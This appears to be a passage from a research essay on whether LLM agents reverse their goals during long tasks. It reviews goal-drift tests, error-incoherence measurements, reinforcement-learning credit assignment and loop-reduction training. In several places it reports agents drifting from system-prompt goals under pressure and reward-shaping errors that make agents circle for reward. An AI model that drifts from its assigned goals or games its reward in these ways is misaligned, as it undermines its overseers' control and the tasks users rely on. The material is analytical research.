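In another test, Menon and colleagues followed the system prompt with a user message that demanded the opposite goal. The two GPT-5 models obeyed the system prompt in every run, and Qwen3-235B obeyed it the next most often. So Qwen3-235B often follows its system prompt over a contrary user message, but not after it has spent 15 quarters acting against that prompt.

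The study's second environment, a hospital emergency room, produced less clear results. The agent has to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, regardless of how ill they are. Its drift score is the fraction of pairs of one insured and one uninsured patient that are in the wrong order. Three insured patients and two uninsured ones make six such pairs. If one uninsured patient is at the front of the queue and the other is at the back, three pairs are wrong and the score is 0.5.

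Most of the newer models resisted 45 steps of pressure to treat the sickest first, but the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did less well. Scores also fluctuated more than in the trading simulation. Inherited drift was weaker, and only Qwen3-235B showed much of it after taking over a run under pressure.

A high drift score doesn't prove that a model's preferences changed, because a model that moves a dying patient to the front may have preferred to treat the sickest all along. The fluctuations are a better place to look for reversals. But the published curves average several runs, so they can't show whether one agent went back and forth or different agents drifted at different times.

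### Thrashing and ruined fixes in longer runs

A coding agent has more opportunity than a fund manager to undo its own work, because each edit changes the program that the next edit builds on. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) examines how such failures relate to episode length. It covers 914 failures caused by the edits themselves, all from runs of SWE-agent, a program for fixing software bugs, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs.

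One category, "confused thrashing", covers agents that make several unsuccessful attempts. It accounts for 10.5% of the failures in the shortest quarter of runs and 52.9% in the longest. This is the steepest rise in inconsistency within episodes that any of these studies reports, but thrashing may be making the runs longer. Suppose every run has the same chance of thrashing, and thrashing adds 50 steps. Thrashing would then be concentrated in the longest quarter, even if agents were no more likely to start thrashing at step 100 than at step 10. *Coherence Collapse* describes this explanation as more likely than length causing thrashing.

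The other category, self-undoing, covers 97 of the 914 failures (10.6%), in which the agent had a nearly correct fix and then damaged it. This is a count, unlike the remark about late bugs in Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6, but it covers only failed runs.

Ruined fixes were no more common in longer runs. We would expect them to be more common if every step after the fix carried the same risk of ruining it, as in the simple models of random reversals. There may still be such a trend, because thrashing accounts for so much of the longest quarter of runs that less is left for every other category. But the result doesn't support the idea that agents become more likely to damage their own work as an episode goes on.

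### Running the same task thirty times

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, made the second kind of measurement. They ran the same model on the same task many times to see whether it failed in the same way each time. They divide its error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance measures how widely the individual results scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from scatter:

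Error-incoherence = Variance / Error

Error-incoherence is 0 for a model that makes the same mistake every time and 1 for a model whose mistakes cancel out on average, so that all of its error comes from scatter.

Suppose two agents each try to fix a bug 30 times, and two tests check every attempt. A pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The first agent always passes the first test and always fails the second. Its results don't vary from one attempt to the next, so its error-incoherence is 0.

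The second agent passes each test in 15 of its 30 attempts. Its average result on each test is 0.5, so its squared bias is (1 − 0.5)², or 0.25. Every individual result is 0.5 away from that average, so the variance is also 0.25. The total error is 0.5 and the error-incoherence is 50%. Both agents have an overall pass rate of 50%, but only the second agent's results vary between attempts at the same test.

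If an agent passes a pass-or-fail test in a share p of its runs, its error is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence on that test is p. If every task has the same number of tests, the error-incoherence across several tests is the agent's average pass rate on the tests it failed, with each test counted once for every failure. A high value therefore means that most of the agent's failures are on tests it can often pass.

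Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3. The tasks included GPQA, a set of difficult science questions; MMLU, which tests general knowledge; and SWE-bench Verified. They also asked the models safety questions, such as whether they would accept being disconnected.

They collected at least 30 samples per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and took three samples with each, so some of the variation comes from the prompt rather than the model's sampling. Their main measure for these questions compares probabilities of answers instead of squared distances, but other versions of the measure gave similar results.

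### Length, budgets and model size

Hägele and colleagues sorted the tasks by how long the models reasoned or how many actions they took. Error-incoherence rose with length for every model and kind of task, which they call their most robust finding in a blog post on the study. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, o3-mini's error-incoherence started lowest and rose most steeply, while o4-mini's started higher and rose less.

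Harder tasks also take longer, so the researchers made a second comparison that holds the task fixed. For each bug in SWE-bench Verified, they split a model's 30 runs at the median number of actions. The half with more actions had substantially higher error-incoherence, although the two halves had similar average scores. They found the same on GPQA when they split the answers by reasoning length.

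The harness may account for part of the result on SWE-bench Verified. It stopped any run that reached 250 messages or one hour and scored it as if the agent had changed nothing. If some of the longer runs finished and others hit the limit, their results would vary even if the agent never changed its mind.

Longer reasoning by itself doesn't seem to make a model's errors less consistent. When Hägele and colleagues gave the models a larger reasoning budget on GPQA, accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning made models erratic, error-incoherence should have risen. It seems more likely that some runs become long because the model is already unsure or struggling. They didn't vary the number of actions in a similar experiment, so this may not apply to agents.

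Larger models made fewer errors, but their error-incoherence did not always fall. As Qwen3 models got larger, it fell on easy MMLU questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 did not.

Hägele and colleagues also trained very small models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve. As the models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, but this variance was measured across different starting points, not across repeated runs from the same one. In their blog post, they reasonably call the relation between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent.

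### Three objections

The first objection is that "incoherence" is a misleading name for the measure. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (RobertM, 2026) gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which counts as highly incoherent because almost all of its error is variance. If the second figure is the squared bias, this model would pass a test in 999 of 1,000 runs, and nobody would normally call it incoherent. Meanwhile, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent.

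A comment under RobertM's post adds that varying behaviour is sometimes best. A good rock-paper-scissors player has to vary their choices unpredictably from game to game, even with the same aim throughout.

A member of Hägele's team accepted part of this criticism in the comments, explaining that they had measured "cross-sample error-consistency" and hadn't studied consistency within a single transcript. The abstract of the conference version of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses the term "incoherence", while the revised paper uses "error-incoherence". The new name is better, but it's still easy to misread as a claim about agents that change their minds.

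Another objection is that long tasks are usually hard tasks, and ignoring difficulty can even reverse the apparent effect of length. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that coding agents' failed runs were between 14% and 112% longer than their successful ones, depending on the agent. But when it compared different agents on the same task, the successful runs were longer on 263 of 416 tasks.

Splitting each task's runs at the median deals with the simplest version of this problem, because both halves face the same task and do about equally well. Another critic has raised a subtler version that the split doesn't deal with. A question might have two answers that a short argument can support and two more that only a long argument can support. Long answers would then vary more than short ones because of the question, whichever model was answering. Similarly, a bug might have one obvious fix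 that takes ten steps and several unusual ones that take forty.

The results for reasoning budgets count somewhat against this explanation, since a larger budget should also have given the models access to more answers. But a model might use the extra reasoning to check its first answer instead of looking for others, so these results are inconclusive.

On pass-or-fail tests, making more mistakes on longer tasks doesn't by itself raise error-incoherence. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance at every step of making a mistake that fails the task. It completes a 10-step task about 90% of the time and a 300-step task about 5% of the time. Its error-incoherence equals its pass rate, so it also falls from about 90% to 5%. On multiple-choice questions, extra mistakes can raise error-incoherence by spreading the answers over several wrong options. But on coding tasks, accumulated mistakes alone can't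 explain a rise with length. The main result is therefore less obvious than a different comment under RobertM's post claims, which reasons that models make more mistakes on harder tasks and that mistakes are a form of variance.

The remaining objection is that error-incoherence combines failures with different causes. An agent may lose track of an instruction it read long before, never look for information it needed, or have everything it needs and still choose badly. The critic who raises this objection proposes repeating the relevant information just before the decision and, separately, giving the agent an explicit way to ask for more. If repeating the information works, the agent had lost track of it. The critic predicts that losing track explains most of the rise in error-incoherence with episode length, but hasn't tested this.

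None of the study's controls answers this objection, because they all compare final results. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that describing incoherent behaviour in more natural settings remains an open problem. This matters because in *Coherence Collapse*, thrashing became much more common in longer runs while ruined fixes did not, and a single score for all failures would have hidden that difference.

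### Different endings without a reversal

An agent can have high error-incoherence without reversing a preference. Suppose the coding agent is almost indifferent between libraries A and B, and only B leads to a program that passes the tests. At step 5, random sampling decides which one it picks. Its context then fills with work on that library, which makes the agent likely to keep using it. Half the runs succeed and half fail, so error-incoherence is 50%, but no run contains a reversal.

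Now suppose a second agent chooses afresh at six points in the episode, again with even odds, and the last choice decides which library the program uses. It also succeeds half the time and has the same error-incoherence, but it switches libraries 2.5 times per run on average. Someone who sees only the final results can't tell the two agents apart, although the second wastes far more work.

Inertia makes the first agent keep whatever it happened to choose first, so each run stays stable but the runs differ from one another. The same habit that carried GPT-4o-mini's drift into other models could therefore produce high error-incoherence with very few reversals.

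One comment under RobertM's post suggests that an agent that picks its goal at random would be unstable. If it loses the record of its choice, it may pick a different goal the next day. This is a good reason to expect that, in some agents, inconsistency between runs is connected to inconsistency within a run. A researcher could test this with a harness that drops the early steps from the agent's context in half of the runs. If reversals were more common in those runs, that would show that memory loss can turn differences between runs into reversals within a run.

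Conversely, a model that wavered between 24 and 48 every time it tried the triangle problem, as in answer thrashing, but always finished with 48 would have an error-incoherence of zero.

### Evidence from newer models

Hägele and colleagues did their research in summer 2025, and nobody appears to have published a direct replication on newer models. The closest evidence is *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), which uses repeated runs of the same tasks by models from 11 families. For each task, it identifies the tool sequence that successful runs usually follow and measures how closely each run keeps to it.

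Runs varied most on tasks that a model completed only some of the time. They varied less on tasks it always failed, because the model tended to take the same wrong path. Failing runs usually moved away from the successful path gradually, not through one early mistake. That conclusion assumes the differences between runs of the same model on the same task are random.

This fits the finding that longer runs vary more, since small departures have more time to add up. But it doesn't measure error-incoherence, and an agent can leave its usual path without changing its preferences. For example, it may try an unusual tool while pursuing the same goal.

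*Beyond pass@1* (2026) proposes a similar-sounding measure, the variance of results on long tasks divided by the variance on short ones. But it calculates the variance between tasks, not between repeated runs of one task. An agent that always completed half of the long tasks and always failed the other half would have a high variance on them, even though repeated runs of each task gave the same result. A high ratio would therefore not replicate the result of Hägele and colleagues.

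Evidence on whether agents keep a goal within one run is slightly more recent, but it also covers no models later than GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. The pressure tests lasted only 30 or 45 steps, while some agents now work for several hundred. Near-zero drift in a short episode may therefore not carry over to the longest tasks, even for the models that Menon and colleagues tested.

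## Does reinforcement learning on long tasks penalise preference reversals?

If reinforcement learning selects against preference reversals, an agent should reverse itself less often after training than before. But the training algorithm uses only actions and returns. It compares several attempts at the same task and makes the actions from the attempts with higher returns more likely.

### One update, step by step

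Developers often train language model agents with policy-gradient methods. The policy is the set of probabilities the model assigns to possible next actions, and each update shifts those probabilities towards actions that came with high returns.

Suppose the coding agent attempts its task eight times, with 40 steps each time. In six attempts it keeps library A, fixes the bug and earns 1. In the other two it switches to B at step 5, starts restoring A at step 19 and runs out of steps, so it earns 0. The update then works like this:

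1. The algorithm averages the eight returns, which gives 0.75.
2. It subtracts this average from each return. The result, the attempt's advantage, is +0.25 for each success and −0.75 for each failure.
3. For every action in every attempt, it works out which change to the model's parameters would make that action more likely.
4. It multiplies each of these changes by the attempt's advantage, adds them all up and moves the parameters a small distance in the resulting direction.

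The decision to go back to A occurs only in the two failed attempts, so it gets a total weight of −1.5 and becomes less likely. If all eight attempts begin by reading the failing test, that action gets a total weight of 6 × 0.25 − 2 × 0.75 = 0, so the update makes it neither more nor less likely.

The penalty applies to every action in the failed attempts, including the good ones. If the agent wrote a short script to reproduce the bug in both failed attempts but in only three of the successful ones, writing the script gets 3 × 0.25 − 2 × 0.75 = −0.75, so the agent becomes less likely to write it, however useful it was. Such coincidences should cancel out over many groups of attempts.

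The decision at step 5 to try B also gets −1.5, although the agent might have finished if it had stayed with B. So training could reduce reversals just by teaching the agent never to leave A. This is one reason to ask later what disposition the training produces.

*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of agents trained mostly on small games, uses a common version of this update called GRPO. GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's returns, which is about 0.43 here, so the advantages become +0.58 and −1.73. The formula in *RAGEN* also spreads each attempt's total weight over its length. If the failed attempts are twice as long as the successful ones, each action in them gets half the penalty it would have got at equal length. This weakens the penalty for reversals, which tend to make attempts longer. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive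 LLM Agents* (2025) instead compares each attempt with the average of the others, which would give +0.29 and −0.86.

In all these versions, there is no penalty when the eight returns are equal. If every attempt succeeds, the average is 1 and every advantage is zero, so training does not penalise two attempts in which the agent reversed its choice but still finished. The advantages are also zero when every attempt fails, even if the agent failed all eight times because it kept changing libraries.

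### When the pressure is strong

For a single decision, the average pressure has a simple formula. Let ρ be the probability that the agent reverses, and L the return it loses if it does. The model controls ρ through an internal score θ, with ρ = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). If the agent would earn V without the reversal, its expected return is V − ρL, and the slope of that return with respect to θ is:

−ρ(1 − ρ)L

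A basic policy-gradient update follows this slope on average. The slope is zero if the agent never reverses in training, if it always reverses, or if reversing makes no difference to the return. So the update discourages reversals only if the agent reverses in some attempts but not others, and reversing lowers the return.

The pressure also weakens as training succeeds. If L is 1, the slope's magnitude is about 0.19 when the agent reverses 25% of the time and about 0.01 when it reverses 1% of the time. With groups of eight attempts and no other cause of failure, an agent that reverses 1% of the time succeeds in all eight about 92% of the time, and those groups produce no update. An agent that fails 95% of its attempts fails all eight about 66% of the time, and those groups produce no update either.

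Qu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LiteResearcher*, deal with this by having the agent try each task eight times before a stage of training, then discarding the tasks it solved every time or never. This requires a good supply of tasks, but *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) points out that interactive environments offer only a limited number with checkable results, so training has to revisit them many times. Once the agent has mastered a task, further training on it does nothing to reduce the agent's remaining reversals.

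L measures only the difference the reversal makes from that point on, so it is zero for a loop that accompanies failure without causing it. The looping gets a negative advantage, but so would anything else the agent might have done in that position. Over many attempts these penalties cancel out, so the update doesn't remove the loop.

Even when a reversal lowers the return, other causes of success and failure can hide the effect. A handful of attempts is enough to show a drop in the chance of finishing from 60% to zero, but for a drop from 60% to 50%, it takes about 200 attempts with a reversal and 200 without before the difference is twice its standard error. Qu and colleagues use 1,024 attempts per update, eight at each of 128 tasks. If a tenth of these contained a reversal, a few updates would be enough to detect even the smaller effect. But that assumes that a penalty for switching libraries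 in one task also makes the model less likely to reverse a different choice in another.

The reward also has to be right. If the answer key is wrong, like the one that gave 48 for the triangle, the same calculation can favour the attempts that went wrong.

### Making lost time count

Training doesn't penalise a reversal that only delays success unless the reward depends on how long the task takes. Suppose the step limit is generous and all eight attempts finish, but two of them take a ten-step detour. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, those two get a reward of 0.99^10, or about 0.904, if the others get 1. The average is then 0.976, and the advantages are −0.072 for the two with the detour and +0.024 for the rest. That penalty is about a tenth of what it was when the two attempts failed.

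Dividing by the standard deviation removes that difference. Six equal returns and two equally lower ones always give +0.58 and −1.73, whether the two attempts lost a tenth of the reward or all of it. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) warns that this can give too much weight to groups whose returns barely differ. In real groups, attempts also differ in length for other reasons, so the detour would account for only part of the difference.

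A penalty of 0.01 points per step would have nearly the same effect here, but it can also teach an agent to give up. If an agent has a 20% chance of finishing after 40 more steps, continuing would earn it 0.2 points on average but lose it 0.4 in penalties, so it scores higher by stopping. Discounting doesn't create this incentive when the only reward is for finishing, because a late reward is still better than none.

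A step limit penalises a detour only if it makes the agent run out of steps. In the Lockbox puzzle, Zenkri and Brock found that agents eventually broke out of their loops, but often had too few of their 20 steps left to finish. If such an agent were being trained, other attempts at the same puzzle that avoided the loop would get a higher return.

A tighter turn limit isn't always better. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) compared two limits while training an agent to answer questions with a search engine. Rewards rose faster at first with ten turns per attempt than with five, but then collapsed. Training with five turns was stable but levelled off. Raising the limit in stages worked better, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 38.25 on the search tasks, against 34.00 for ordinary training. *AgentGym-RL* attributes the collapse partly to unproductive actions that a long limit allows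 early in training. That is plausible, but the published curves can't confirm it because they show reward, not repeated actions.

### Rewards for going in circles

Under some reward functions, an agent can collect reward by going in circles. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Because the goal was far away, they added a reward for moving towards it, a technique called shaping. At first they didn't penalise the agent for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

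Suppose the agent gets a point for every metre it moves closer to a distant goal and loses none for moving away. By going round a circle 40 metres across, it can get about 40 points per lap without ever arriving. A developer could make the same mistake with the coding agent by awarding 0.1 points whenever a test starts to pass and subtracting nothing when one stops. The agent could then score more by breaking and repairing a test than by moving on, in which case training would select for self-undoing.

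Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which shaping rewards avoid this problem. The developer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as the number of tests that pass. A move from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. They proved that adding F doesn't change which policies are best. They also proved a converse, that an extra reward without this form will change the best policy in at least some environments.

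Without discounting, γ is 1 and F is just the change in potential. Suppose the apples have a potential of 0, the bananas 1 and the carrots 2. Walking from the apples to the bananas earns 1, walking on to the carrots earns another 1, and returning to the apples loses 2, so the full circuit earns nothing. The same is true of any closed cycle, because the potential of every state on it is added once and subtracted once:

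[Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … + [Φ(s₁) − Φ(sₙ)] = 0

With discounting, a cycle of n steps that starts and ends in s earns (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s), which may not be zero, but the theorem still holds.

This kind of shaping removes any net reward for doing and undoing the same work, but doesn't penalise it. An agent that repairs a test and breaks it again gets the same total reward as one that never touched it, so training still needs a discount, length penalty or step limit to make the lost time count. Shaping does show where the mistake happened, because the agent loses reward at the step where the test breaks. That helps only if the algorithm assigns credit to individual actions, rather than updating on the total reward for a whole attempt.

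### Comparing choices made in the same state

Feng and colleagues' method, GiGPO, does assign credit to individual actions. It keeps the comparison between whole attempts and adds a comparison between actions taken in the same state. Whenever a state of the environment occurs more than once in a group of attempts, the algorithm calculates the discounted return that followed each action taken there, then subtracts the average of these returns from each.

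Suppose the coding agent has 400 steps, switches to B at step 5, has A back by step 31 and fixes the bug at step 50. The program is in the same state at steps 5 and 31. With a discount factor of 0.99, the reward is worth 0.64 at step 5, when it is 45 steps away, and 0.83 at step 31, when it is 19 steps away. The average is about 0.73, so switching to B scores about −0.1 and starting on the bug scores about +0.1. Comparing these two actions therefore penalises the detour even though the attempt succeeded, whereas comparing whole attempts would have rewarded the detour along with every other step.

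Without discounting, both actions would get the same return. The difference between them also disappears if the attempt fails, unless another attempt passed through the same state and succeeded.

A more serious limitation is that two visits to the same state may not present the same decision. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) points out that the method can compare choices made after different amounts of progress on the task. For example, an agent might have to leave a website's front page to look up a password, then come back and log in. The front page is the same both times, so looking up the password gets a lower score than logging in, although the agent couldn't have logged in without it. The method can therefore penalise a necessary trip as if it were a reversal.

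A model of 1.5 billion parameters solved 86.1% of household tasks in ALFWorld when trained with GiGPO, compared with 72.8% when trained with GRPO. On shopping tasks in WebShop, it solved 67.4% with GiGPO and 56.8% with GRPO. Feng and colleagues also tracked how often states recurred during training in ALFWorld. They ran eight attempts per task, so if a state occurred more than eight times, at least one attempt must have returned to it. At training iteration 10, about 22% of states occurred ten times or more. By iteration 75 this had fallen to about 15%, and by iteration 140 most states occurred six to eight times, or about once per attempt.

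Returns to earlier states became rarer as the agent improved. Feng and colleagues don't give the same counts for GRPO, so the change may have come from training in general rather than from comparing actions. The counts also include returns made for reasons other than a preference reversal.

### Repeated actions before and after training

Qu and colleagues report a similar change in a 4-billion-parameter research agent. They first trained it to imitate successful runs by a stronger agent, leaving out any run that repeated the same tool call more than three times. It still often got stuck repeating searches or reopening pages, which was a leading cause of its wrong answers.

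They then trained it with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no penalty for length or repetition. Over 420 updates, the average reward rose from about 0.42 to 0.70. The average attempt fell from about 30 turns to 24, and the share of attempts that ran out of space before finishing fell from about 28% to 2%.

Qu and colleagues conclude that training on outcomes alone taught the agent to stop repeating itself. Such training could penalise repetition, because an agent that reaches the length limit before answering earns no reward. But the researchers don't plot the number of repeated actions, and an agent that searches more skilfully would also need fewer turns. They also raised the length limit by half after 220 updates, which may explain part of the fall in unfinished attempts, though not the shorter average length.

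*Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* measured how often an agent gave up after a failed call to an app, which is closer to abandoning a subgoal. The rate fell from 0.23 to 0.076 after training on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps, with a limit of 40 interactions. However, the main analysis doesn't count loops or reversals, and giving up after a failure can be a reasonable response to new information.

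*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed counts. It defines a looping action as a tool call that repeats any earlier call in the episode and returns the same result. The main tests use Qwen3-8B on 300 tasks from CodeGym, where agents solve problems through long series of tool calls. The harness summarises the agent's history whenever it gets too long.

*DeLoop* compares several kinds of training. Some use GRPO with a reward that either subtracts points for each looping action or adds points for matching a known correct action. Others use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes two possible actions after the same history and trains the model to make one more likely relative to the other. In the paper's own method, which uses DPO, the rejected action is a loop and the favoured one is the next different, non-looping action from the same run.

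| Training | Runs with a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% |
| GRPO, rewarding correct actions | 52.7% | 25.0% |
| Imitation of successful runs | 42.7% | 21.3% |
| DPO, based on task success | 34.7% | 25.7% |
| GRPO, penalising each looping action | 15.0% | 24.7% |
| DPO, loops against later actions (*DeLoop*) | 6.1% | 25.9% |

Penalising each looping action worked far better than giving a single reward for the whole episode, which left loops in 47.3% of runs. The policy-gradient example would lead us to expect this, because a reward for the whole episode spreads the blame over every action.

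Rewarding correct actions hardly reduced looping when attempts rarely differed, with only 2.7% of groups containing different rewards. Partial credit raised that share to 5.3% and reduced the loop rate to 49.3%. With more varied sampling, the share rose to 20.5% and the loop rate fell to 32.7%.

The most direct test of the conjecture would have been GRPO with task success as the reward, but Chen and colleagues didn't run it because they expected one reward per episode to give too little signal. The closest substitute is the DPO training based on task success, where the rejected action is a random step from a failed run. Runs with loops failed 85% of the time and runs without them 68%, so a random step from a failed run is more likely to be part of a loop than one from a successful run. That may be why loops became rarer even though nobody had labelled them.

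But unlike a policy-gradient update, this method can penalise loops that merely accompany failure. Many of the penalised loops seem to have been of this kind, because removing loops didn't help Qwen3-8B solve more tasks. Its success rate stayed between 24.7% and 25.9% whether 57%, 15% or 6% of its runs contained a loop. When Chen and colleagues also tried a harness that refused to run repeated calls, the success rate was 25.3%, but this test is weaker because the agent kept proposing the blocked calls and saved almost no steps.

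For this model on these tasks, L seems close to zero, so a reward for success alone would do little to discourage loops. *DeLoop* helped larger models more, raising the success rate from 45.1% to 52.3% for Qwen3-14B and from 37.7% to 44.8% for Qwen3-32B. Perhaps the larger models had the skill to solve more of the tasks once they stopped looping, and the smaller one did not.

The trained agents often avoided loops by stopping, so a low loop rate can mean that an agent barely attempts the task. Chen and colleagues took 250 points where the untrained model had looped and recorded each model's preferred next action. The untrained model chose to end the task at 3.6% of these points, compared with 26.0% after GRPO with a penalty for loops. The share of points where the model chose the action that had originally broken the loop hardly changed, at 18.8% against 20.8%. A version of *DeLoop* with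 a higher learning rate looped in only 0.7% of runs, but its average run lasted 1.6 steps and its success rate fell to 19.3%.

*DeLoop* also reduced useful repetition. An agent sometimes repeats a call to check whether something has changed, and repeats that returned new information fell from 10.6% of steps to 5.8%. An agent trained this way might be less willing to go back to library A after learning that B doesn't work, although nobody tested that.

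### Training that adds repetition

In the *RAGEN* experiments, reinforcement learning made agents more repetitive. The smallest models had half a billion parameters and played simple games, such as choosing between two slot machines. They reasoned about the machines in varied ways early in training, but later produced nearly the same phrases each time, and their performance eventually collapsed. Wang and colleagues call this an "Echo Trap".

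This repetition is in the agents' reasoning across many attempts, not in their actions within one episode. But it can weaken the pressure against reversals, because attempts that follow the same template tend to earn the same return, and a group of equal returns produces no update. In FrozenLake runs trained with PPO, a policy-gradient method, the spread of returns dropped at about update 40, and the average reward collapsed at about update 90. When Wang and colleagues trained only on the half of the tasks whose returns varied most, the collapse didn't happen.

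*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a clearer example of training that increases wavering, although on maths problems rather than agent tasks. It compares Qwen3-8B before and after training with rubric rewards, which score responses against a list of criteria. The average response contained 0.9 self-correcting phrases before training and 25.4 after. With a second version of the rewards, which scores individual steps, the average after training was 14.8.

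The share of responses with loops still fell, from 56.8% to 48.1% with ordinary rubrics and to 26.5% with scores for individual steps. The test for a loop includes repeated headings and paragraphs as well as more than 20 self-corrections, so this share can fall while self-corrections rise. The published figures imply that overall accuracy rose from about 22% to 39% with ordinary rubrics and to 50% with scores for individual steps. Training therefore made the model more accurate and made it correct itself far more often. Some of those corrections were presumably useful, and a reward for good answers does not penalise harmless wavering.

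### What a direct test would need

None of these studies separates preference reversals from other causes of looping. In *DeLoop*, lost memory explains many of the loops. When Chen and colleagues deleted the record of the agent's latest tool call, the agent repeated that call 48.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% when the record was kept. Training an agent to cope better with a missing record would reduce loops without changing any preference.

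The same study comes closest to measuring a preference before and after training. At the 250 points where the untrained model had looped, it gave a higher probability to the action that later broke the loop than to the looping action 49.6% of the time, no better than chance. A version of *DeLoop* trained on data from two additional sources did so 69.2% of the time. Training can therefore change how a model ranks two actions, but the test doesn't show whether the ranking stays the same throughout an episode, because it compares different choices at different points instead of repeating the same choice.

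A direct test could add training to the experiment on copied episodes, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between finished programs that use A and B. A researcher would train two copies of a model on the same coding tasks and reward them only for passing the tests, without discounting or a length penalty. One copy would have a limit of 40 steps and the other 400. Before and after training, the researcher would give each copy complete and correct summaries of its episodes and count how often its majority choice changed.

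If training penalises reversals as the formula predicts, they should become rarer under the 40-step limit, and their frequency should change much less under the 400-step limit, where a detour rarely lowers the return. If reversals fell equally under both limits, some other effect of training would be responsible. If loops became rarer under the 40-step limit but the choices in the copies changed as often as before, training would have reduced wasted work without making the agent's preferences more stable.

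## Does this pressure produce stable preferences or only a habit of sticking to plans?

If training stops the coding agent from switching libraries halfway through its task, its preference between A and B may have become stable. Or the preference may change as often as before, but the agent no longer acts on the changes.

An agent with stable preferences earns the same return as one with only a habit of sticking to plans, as long as both take the same actions. Which of the two training produces therefore depends on what the model was like at the start and on which change to its parameters is easiest to make.

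An agent can also raise its return a great deal without its preferences becoming any more stable. In the model where a reversal destroys all progress, saving the work after every ten units cut the expected time for 100 units from 3,360 steps to 134. The agent would gain just as much by reconsidering only at every tenth step, even with the same 5% chance of reversing each time it reconsidered.

### Five substitutes for a stable ranking

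At least five mechanisms would keep the coding agent from undoing its work:

- **Commitment.** The agent decides at step 5 to rewrite the program for B and doesn't compare the libraries again until it has finished.
- **Inertia.** The agent continues whatever pattern its log contains. Thirteen steps of work on B make a fourteenth likely, whichever library it would pick with an empty log.
- **A rule against going back.** Once the agent has rejected A, it treats A as unavailable.
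- **A random choice that it keeps.** The agent has no view about the libraries, picks B by chance and builds on it.
- **A block in the harness.** It refuses to reinstall a library that the agent has removed.

Training can separate a stable ranking from some of the habits that resemble it if the tasks contain surprises. Suppose an agent has chosen library B over library A, and a test at step 18 shows that B can't read dates before 1970. An agent that ranks the libraries by how well they suit the program will go back to A. An agent that sticks to its plan out of habit will continue with B and fail, as will one that can't return to a rejected option. If such surprises are common in training, persisting regardless of the evidence earns less reward. But an agent that commits to its plans with the right exceptions would do just as well as one with a stable ranking.

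A researcher could separate the remaining explanations by experiment. Editing the log to show thirteen steps of work on A should make an inert agent continue with A. If the agent chose at random, rerunning the task from the first step should produce each library in about half the runs. To test for commitment, the researcher could ask the agent mid-task to pick a library for some other program. Its plan doesn't cover that choice, so an unstable ranking would show up in the answers.

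The block in the harness is a special case because it can prevent training from changing the model. If the software stops every attempt to go back, and the blocked attempts barely lower the return, training puts little pressure on the model to stop making them. The model may then start switching again when someone runs it in a harness without the block.

### The same reversal under three rules of choice

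Suppose the agent's reward is the share of ten tests that pass. If it stays with A, six will pass. If it rewrites the program for B and keeps B, all ten will pass. If it switches to B and then back to A, it will run out of time with two passing. At step 5 the agent ranks these outcomes by reward, but it can foresee that at step 18 it will prefer going back to A.

What it does depends on its rule for making a series of choices. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, an essay on choice over time, sets out three standard rules:

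- A naive agent picks the plan it likes best now, takes one step and then picks again. It switches to B intending to stay, goes back at step 18 and earns 0.2.
- A sophisticated agent works backwards from what it will want later. It realises that it wouldn't keep B, so its real choice is between 0.6 and 0.2, and it stays with A.
- A resolute agent picks the best plan on the assumption that it will carry the plan out, and then does so even when it would rather do something else. It switches to B, keeps B at step 18 and earns 1.

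The planner that was unaware of its bias was naive in this sense, and the one that foresaw its bias was sophisticated. The job candidate would have been resolute if she had committed herself to refusing all three of the dean's offers.

All three agents undergo the same change of preference at step 18, but only the naive agent undoes its work. Training on this reward would favour the resolute agent over the sophisticated one, and both over the naive one. An agent whose ranking never changes would earn 1, the same as the resolute agent, so training would not favour one over the other.

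For this one choice, the resolute agent arguably does have a stable preference. If a preference is whatever ranking guides the choice at the time, the agent's ranking from step 5 still guides it at step 18. A stable preference differs from a habit of sticking to plans in choices the plan doesn't cover, such as which library to use for another program. An agent with a stable preference for B would use B there too, while the resolute agent's answer would depend on whether somebody asked it at step 5 or step 18.

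### When to reopen a decision

Sticking to the plan helped because the plan was good. If the agent's judgement had been better at step 18 than at step 5, sticking to the plan would have been a mistake. An agent therefore needs a way to decide when to reconsider.

In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack tests an answer she had proposed with the philosopher Michael Bratman and David Israel. The agent commits to its current goals and filters out options that conflict with them. It weighs such an option only if the option looks important enough to trigger a preset override. With this filter, the coding agent would ignore a remark in the documentation that A is slightly faster, but would reopen the choice if it found that B lacks a feature the program needs.

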